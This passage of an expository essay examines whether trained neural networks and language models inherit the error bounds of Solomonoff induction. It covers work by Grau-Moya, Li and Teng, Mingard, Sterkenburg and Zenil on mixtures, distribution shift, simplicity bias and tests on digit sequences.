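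In the comments on his post, two readers argue about whether Solomonoff's bound already settles the matter. One says it does, because it limits total expected error. The other answers that a program with aims of its own could stay far below that limit and still choose when to be wrong. The second reader is right about the mathematics, because the bound doesn't limit when errors occur, which is also why it doesn't protect the driver on the bridge. But the bound's failure to exclude such programs isn't evidence that they have much weight. The argument that they do rests on guesses about other universes that nobody can check.

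### What the four positions can accept

People who think universal induction is reliable can accept all the arithmetic about the bridge. They can add that any predictor able to learn that the bridge is safe would also have been wrong when it changed, and that the loss their predictor incurs while recovering doesn't grow with the length of the record. But they can't use finite total error as a reason to trust the forecast for one particular lorry. If they advise the haulage firm, they also need a further argument that its largest stakes don't tend to coincide with changes.

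Someone who holds the conditional view will point out that "one in a million" comes from the prior. A gruesome computer with the date of the collapse built in would have given the first 0 a high probability. But her own probabilities are under a similar constraint. If they are coherent and give the bridge any chance of standing forever, the chances she gives to a collapse at each successive lorry must add up to a finite total, so most of the distant ones must be very small.

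The argument that universal induction is the best available method also still holds, because the regret bound already allows for a rival that knows the date to incur K(n) fewer bits of loss. However, the bound counts a bit lost on an ordinary lorry the same as a bit lost on the nuclear flask. A firm could reasonably prefer a method that is more cautious about heavy loads, even if its total loss is slightly higher.

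Those who want a known link between old cases and new ones would send an inspector. Suppose she finds cracks and reports that the bridge will fall within the next thousand crossings. The chance of a collapse under the next lorry is then about one in a thousand, and the expected loss on an ordinary crossing rises from £5 to £5,000, for a payment of £10. A universalist can accept this estimate too by adding the report to the data, provided the predictor has also learned how cracks affect steel. Both sides would close the bridge, but they would still disagree about whether metallurgy or the prior justifies the inspector's estimate.

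## Whether trained networks inherit the guarantee

Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, so people rely on learned predictors such as language models. Putnam proved that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, so no network can inherit the whole guarantee. A network may inherit part of it, because a network that learns to predict many different sources ends up close to a weighted average of them.

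### How training produces a mixture

Suppose a programmer prepares 1,600 training sequences about bread, half from the source "always 1" and half from tosses of a fair coin. She trains a network to predict each next symbol with as little log loss as possible, without labelling the sequences by source. All 800 sequences from "always 1" begin with 111, as do about 100 from the coin. Of these 900 or so, about 850 continue with a 1. The forecast that minimises the loss after 111 therefore gives 1 a probability of 850/900, or 17/18, which is also the forecast of the two-source mixture. Nobody has to program Bayes's rule into the network. After training, its internal settings stay fixed, and it adapts to a new sequence only through the symbols it has read so far.

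Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, proposed doing this with random programs instead of two sources. A universal computer that reads coin tosses prints strings with the probabilities of the Solomonoff–Levin version, M. So a network that fitted enough of these strings perfectly would predict as M does. Nobody can generate the full data, because some programs run forever, some outputs never end, and programs can be any length. The researchers therefore limit the number of steps and the lengths of the program and output. They prove that the frequencies in the data converge to M as these limits and the number of samples grow.

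The proof covers the frequencies in the data. To extend it to the network, Grau-Moya and colleagues have to assume that the network can represent those frequencies and that training finds the right settings. They call these assumptions unrealistic. Most random programs are uninteresting, so it helps to favour some over others when sampling. In their programming language, this yields 137 times as many interesting programs. They prove that the mixture remains universal under mild conditions, because the change is equivalent to choosing a different universal computer. But like any change of computer, it may greatly alter the weights of particular sources.

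Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review this line of work in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. Li and Teng credit them with stressing the open problem of extending the theory to networks that only approximate the ideal.

### What the networks learned

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the idea on sources whose exact mixture a program can calculate. In a variable-order Markov source, the probability of the next symbol depends on the last few symbols, and how many of them matter varies with the context. The context tree weighting algorithm averages over all such sources up to a chosen depth, so it gives the best possible forecasts for a network to match.

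The researchers trained several kinds of network in three sizes, including transformers and LSTMs (an older design that carries information forward in a fixed-size memory), and tested them on 6,000 new sequences of 256 symbols from the training distribution. Larger networks had lower regret, and the largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched context tree weighting. The LSTMs also kept predicting well on sequences of 1,024 symbols. In a separate experiment, large transformers trained on the output of random programs did well on other prediction tasks, which the researchers take as a sign that the networks had learned generally useful patterns.

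The Markov result is good evidence that training can produce a close copy of a Bayesian mixture, since the exact answer was available for comparison. But the score is an average over sources, weighted by their training proportions. A network could match the mixture on that average and still predict badly on a source that supplied one in a million training sequences.

### A small average gap can hide a large error

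Li and Teng work out how badly. They measure the gap between the network and the mixture ξ by η (the Greek letter eta), the network's expected extra log loss on a whole sequence drawn from ξ. If the gap is at most η bits, the network's total expected squared error on a source of weight w is at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

For a source of weight 2⁻²⁰ and a gap of 0.01 bits, the first term in the brackets is 20 and the second is 10,486. This makes the limit about 11,500, compared with about 14 for the exact mixture. Another of their theorems implies a lower limit for the network, about 7,900.

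An example shows why no proof could remove the second term. Suppose a deterministic source has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ in the mixture, and its sequence begins with a string that no other source in the mixture can produce. The mixture then gives this string a probability of 2⁻²⁰. The network copies the mixture everywhere except after this string, where it gives each symbol a probability of ½ for the next 10,485 steps. Each of these forecasts adds one bit to the loss, but only one in 2²⁰ sequences drawn from the mixture reaches them, so the gap is just under 0.01 bits. When this source generates the data, the network always makes these forecasts. Each has a squared error of ½, for a total of more than 5,200.

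Li and Teng prove that a universal mixture contains infinitely many sources on which an error of this order is possible. Each source in one such family outputs m 1s, a 0, m patternless digits, and then 0s forever. The theorem shows that some predictor within the allowed gap would fail on these sources, but not whether training would produce such a predictor.

Goldberg and colleagues name cryptography as an obstacle to very general learning. A cipher can expand a 128-bit key into an endless stream of binary digits. If the cipher's program takes 200 bits, the universal mixture loses at most about 328 bits on the whole stream. But if the cipher is secure, no predictor that runs in a reasonable time can do noticeably better than guessing, so a trained network will lose about a million bits on a million digits. No practical network can therefore come near Solomonoff's bound on this stream, even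 though its complexity is modest.

An η of 0.01 bits is also very hard to achieve, because η is the total over the whole sequence. A network that loses only 0.001 bits per symbol more than the mixture has an η of 10 bits on sequences of 10,000 symbols. The squared error at a single step can't exceed 2, so the total over such a sequence can't exceed 20,000 for any network. With an η of 10, the theorem's limit on that total is below 20,000 only for sources that supplied more than about one in 2,800 of the training sequences. For rarer sources, the theorem doesn't rule out the network being wrong at every step.

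The error is much smaller when averaged over the training mixture. Li and Teng prove that approximation adds at most (ln 2)η to the average squared error, or about 0.007 if η is 0.01. The example is consistent with this bound, because a total error of 5,200 on a source of weight 2⁻²⁰ adds only 0.005 to the average.

The proof relies on the mixture's forecast being an average of the sources' forecasts. Suppose two sources are equally probable given the symbols so far, and the next symbol is a 1 with probability 1 under the first and ½ under the second. The mixture forecasts ¾, which is ¼ away from the probability under either source, so its squared error is 0.0625. A network that forecasts 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 under the first source and 0.09 under the second, or 0.065 on average. The difference, 0.0025, is the square of the distance between 0.8 and ¾. Summed over all steps, the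 network's average error equals the mixture's average error plus the squared distance between their forecasts.

Li and Teng suggest that this helps to explain why language models score well on benchmarks and poorly on some rare tasks. They mention that distillation, which trains a small network to copy a larger one, can similarly improve average results while worsening results for underrepresented groups. The explanation is plausible, but their average counts each source in proportion to its share of the training data. A benchmark's designers choose their own weights, so a high score may mean more or less than the theorem guarantees.

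### When the sources appear in different proportions

A second theorem covers a shift in which the same sources appear in use but in new proportions. If no source's share grows by more than a factor of C, the network's average squared error exceeds that of a mixture with the new proportions by at most

(ln 2) × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

Suppose 1% of a network's training texts are in Welsh and people use it only on Welsh, with the different kinds of Welsh text in the same proportions as before. Each Welsh source's share is now 100 times larger. If η is 0.01, the network's total squared error on a Welsh text is on average at most 8.9 more than that of a predictor built for Welsh alone. The table gives this limit for other values, and the corresponding limit for the exact mixture.

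| Largest growth in a source's share (C) | Exact training mixture | Network with η = 0.01 | Network with η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.007 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 97 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 811 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 14 | 7,900 | 7.3 million |

The exact mixture handles large shifts well because its error bound grows only with the logarithm of C, while the network's grows in proportion to C. If the training data contained no Welsh, no finite C exists and the theorem doesn't apply. The support condition for covariate shift imposes a similar restriction. The network might still predict Welsh well, perhaps because it was trained on a related language, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

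The choice of universal computer matters more for a network too. Moving between two computers that differ by at most ten bits can multiply a source's weight by as much as 4¹⁰, or 2²⁰, which is the last row of the table. An exact mixture built on the wrong computer has an extra error of at most 14, while a network trained to approximate that mixture may have an extra error in the thousands. This makes the universalists' frequent reply to critics, that the choice of computer makes only a constant difference, much weaker for learned predictors, because their constant is exponential in the number of bits.

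Developers can reduce this problem by changing the training data. If they make an important family of sources 10% of the data, no source's share can grow by more than a factor of ten when people use the network only on that family. The limit is then 3.2, however rare the family was originally, provided the network still gets within 0.01 bits of the new mixture. Li and Teng apply the same reasoning to fine-tuning, where developers train an existing network further on a new task. With half new data and half old, each share can at most double, and the limit for each is about 0.9. Li and Teng also consider training on the average of the squared log loss, which penalises large losses more heavily and replaces η/w with its square root.

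Except for the squared loss, these remedies work only if developers know which sources will matter. A developer who adds Welsh texts is predicting that people will use the network on Welsh. That prediction is the kind of local knowledge Norton thinks every induction needs.

### Changes within a sequence

A network that takes the growing bus record as input has an advantage over the mushroom app because it receives each outcome. But its ability to adapt to a new timetable depends on whether its training data included such changes.

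Suppose the training records come from two bus companies. Each bus is early with probability 0.99 at one company and 0.01 at the other, and these probabilities never change. If a commuter's bus is early for 300 mornings and late from then on, a mixture of these two sources keeps forecasting an early bus until about morning 600, like the pool of 1,024 predictors. A network that minimised its training loss perfectly would do the same, so better training on these data wouldn't make it adapt sooner.

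A real network might do better or worse, because training hardly constrains its predictions after 300 early buses followed by five late ones. Fewer than one training record in 100 billion would contain that sequence, so these predictions have almost no effect on the training loss. They depend on how the network extends patterns it learned from more ordinary records. Universal training data contain programs that switch from one pattern to another, but most particular switches have very small weights, so the η/w term is large for them.

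The length of the training sequences sets another limit. If a network has trained on sequences of 256 symbols, a small gap over those symbols implies nothing about symbol 257. Solomonoff's bound, by contrast, covers the whole infinite sequence. Li and Teng list longer sequences as an open problem and suggest that a network might keep training as new observations arrive.

They also prove a result for a finite number of training sequences, but its constants can be astronomically large. The proof requires the frequency of every possible string in the sample to be close to its true probability. If the mixture allows every string of 100 binary symbols, at least one has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, and the proof then needs more than 10⁶¹ training sequences. Networks that learn from far fewer must generalize by some means other than matching these frequencies. A network may also give zero probability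 to an event it never saw in training, which makes its log loss infinite if the event occurs.

Li and Teng's paper is a preprint. They used AI tools to develop and draft all of its proofs, then checked and revised them, and they take responsibility for the result. Several of the main arguments, including those about the rare string and the average of forecasts, are short enough to check by hand.

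### Whether networks prefer simple functions

A network's inductive bias determines whatever behaviour its training data leave open. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues looked for such a bias in simple networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. According to Sterkenburg, they found that when a network's settings were chosen at random, the probability of each function roughly followed 2 to the power of minus the function's complexity, which they estimated with a standard compression method called Lempel–Ziv. A function ten bits more complex would then be about a thousand times less likely.

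A function of seven yes-or-no inputs is a table of 128 answers, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. If random network settings made them all equally likely, we would never expect to see the one that always answers "yes". Mingard and colleagues think a bias towards simple functions would help explain why networks generalise well, if real data are simple in the same way. They also report that this bias doesn't depend much on how the random settings are chosen, and that other measures of complexity give similar results.

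Some researchers compare trained networks to Solomonoff induction, since both allow every hypothesis and give simpler ones exponentially more weight. Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison adds anything. He objects that any computable method approximates Solomonoff's predictor for some choice of computer, and this objection applies directly to networks. By this standard, even a network biased towards the most complicated functions would count as an approximation.

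Sterkenburg's objection refutes the bare claim that networks approximate Solomonoff induction, but not the experimental finding. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with a particular compression method, and the networks might have failed to match it. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding is interesting, and he thinks the next step is to find out which kinds of data suit this bias and which don't.

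Ebtekar and colleagues are more optimistic, and think there is preliminary evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. They note that leading designs are moving towards general, even universal, forms of computation. Their proposal to choose the computer based on the information already available also partly answers Sterkenburg, because it rules out a computer designed afterwards to favour one network.

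A preference for simple functions doesn't reliably help when the data change. Like a universal prior, it favours the old bus timetable right up to the change, though it may help a network recover after a few late buses. The mushroom app gets no such evidence. If "white mushrooms of this shape are edible" is the simplest rule that fits the Scottish photographs, a strong preference for simplicity makes the app more likely to apply that rule in Japan.

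### What minimising log loss implies

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the comparison for a different reason. A model's expected log loss equals the entropy of the training data (the loss that no model can avoid) plus the relative entropy between the data and the model. The loss is lowest when the model matches the data. This formula doesn't give more weight to shorter programs, so minimising the loss doesn't by itself produce Solomonoff's predictor.

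This is correct and compatible with what Grau-Moya and colleagues did. Their networks also minimise ordinary log loss, and the preference for short programs comes from the training data, which random programs generate. A language model learns mainly from text that people wrote, so the weight of each source in the mixture it approximates depends on how much similar text the developers collected. Zenil and colleagues stress that choices about what to collect, filter or repeat therefore partly determine how the model generalises. They claim only that the training objective doesn't ensure that a transformer learns something like Solomonoff induction, not that it is incapable of doing so.

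They discuss a construction by Wan and Mei that seems to show the opposite. Combining a language model with a text encoded using the model's predictions gives a program that prints the text. The lower the model's loss on the text, the shorter the code and the more weight the program has in the universal mixture. But that weight is only a lower bound on the probability the mixture assigns to the text. Other programs may contribute much more and favour different continuations. Wan and Mei have to assume that the programs built from the model account for most of that probability.

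Zenil and colleagues also argue that compression methods like the one Mingard and colleagues used are a weak test of algorithmic simplicity. These methods shorten a string mainly by finding repeated blocks. The binary digits of π, for example, can be generated by a short program but contain no repetition that these methods can exploit. A network's bias could therefore closely match these compression measures without being a bias towards short programs in general.

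### Tests on unfamiliar sequences

Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, trained transformers on 165 gigabytes of raw bytes from text, images or sound and measured how well the models compressed data. Even small models did well on several kinds of data if they had trained on them. They generally did poorly on kinds that were missing from training, although large general-purpose models transfer better. A transformer predicts each byte from a limited stretch of the bytes before it, and for the small models those bytes weren't enough to make up for the missing training data.

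Zenil and colleagues ran a more controlled test with 48 sequences, each generated by one of 11,250 deterministic rules. Each predictor received the first 16 bits of a sequence and predicted the next 64. A small transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54% of the later bits right, barely better than guessing. It was also badly overconfident, with an average log loss of 6.89 on the next bit, compared with at most 1 for a constant forecast of one half. An equal mixture of all the rules that fitted the first 16 bits got 75% right.

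The mixture had a large advantage because its list of rules was certain to include the right one. The transformer had not been trained on other sequences, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained on many sources. More surprisingly, a mixture favouring shorter programs got only 65% right. In this test, having the right rules on the list helped more than favouring simple ones. This fits Sterkenburg's view that universal prediction works because of domination rather than simplicity.

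In their largest test, Zenil and colleagues had 26 versions of existing language models, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), predict the next digit in sequences of 0, 1 and 2. They compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which, like Laplace's rule, predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a tenth of its weight can never trail it by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. On its worst 24-digit sequence, each of the 26 models trailed the code by more than that. The best was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

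Missing the 3.32-bit limit isn't strong evidence against the models, because a mixture could give the code much less than a tenth of its weight. The researchers therefore followed some of the models for 256 digits. Three of them settled about 7 to 13 bits behind the code. A mixture that gave the code a weight between 2⁻⁷ and 2⁻¹³ would do the same, so over this length these three behaved as though they had a regret bound. Three others kept falling further behind. Their deficit grew more slowly than the sequence length, so their average loss per digit still approached the code's, but the deficit showed no sign of a fixed limit.

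A network trained only on the test's own rules did far worse. Zenil and colleagues built a list of 177,591 deterministic rules and trained the network on sequences from it. On its worst sequence, it finished 112 bits behind the simple code and was still losing about 5 bits per digit. The theory of mixtures does not protect the network here because deterministic rules never generate random digits, so the training mixture contained no source like the one the simple code is designed for. A reference mixture that gave the code a weight of one tenth stayed within 3.32 bits of it on the same sequences. Adding one simple predictor to a mixture can therefore protect it against data that its other members predict poorly.

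These results depend on how the researchers extracted predictions from the models. They counted only the probability each model gave to the three digits and discarded the rest, which was 83% of the total for one model. The three models that settled were also among those that put the most probability on other symbols, so discarding it may explain part of their apparent success. The tests also do not establish whether larger models behave more like a mixture that favours short programs. One family of models seemed to become more like such a mixture as size increased and another seemed to become less like it, but some of the results changed when the researchers put spaces between the digits. Zenil and colleagues limit their conclusion to models used as digit predictors in this format.

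One last experiment replaced the trained networks with programs that search through explicit rules, to measure how much the true outcomes matter. Each program began with eight bits of a sequence and added one more in each of 14 rounds. When a program added its own predictions, its rule fitted all the bits it had accepted but predicted 54% of the rest of the sequence correctly. When it added true bits from random positions, accuracy reached 99%, and when it chose the positions itself, accuracy reached 100%. A language model that writes a long answer without outside information is in the first situation, because more and more of the text it adapts to is its own.
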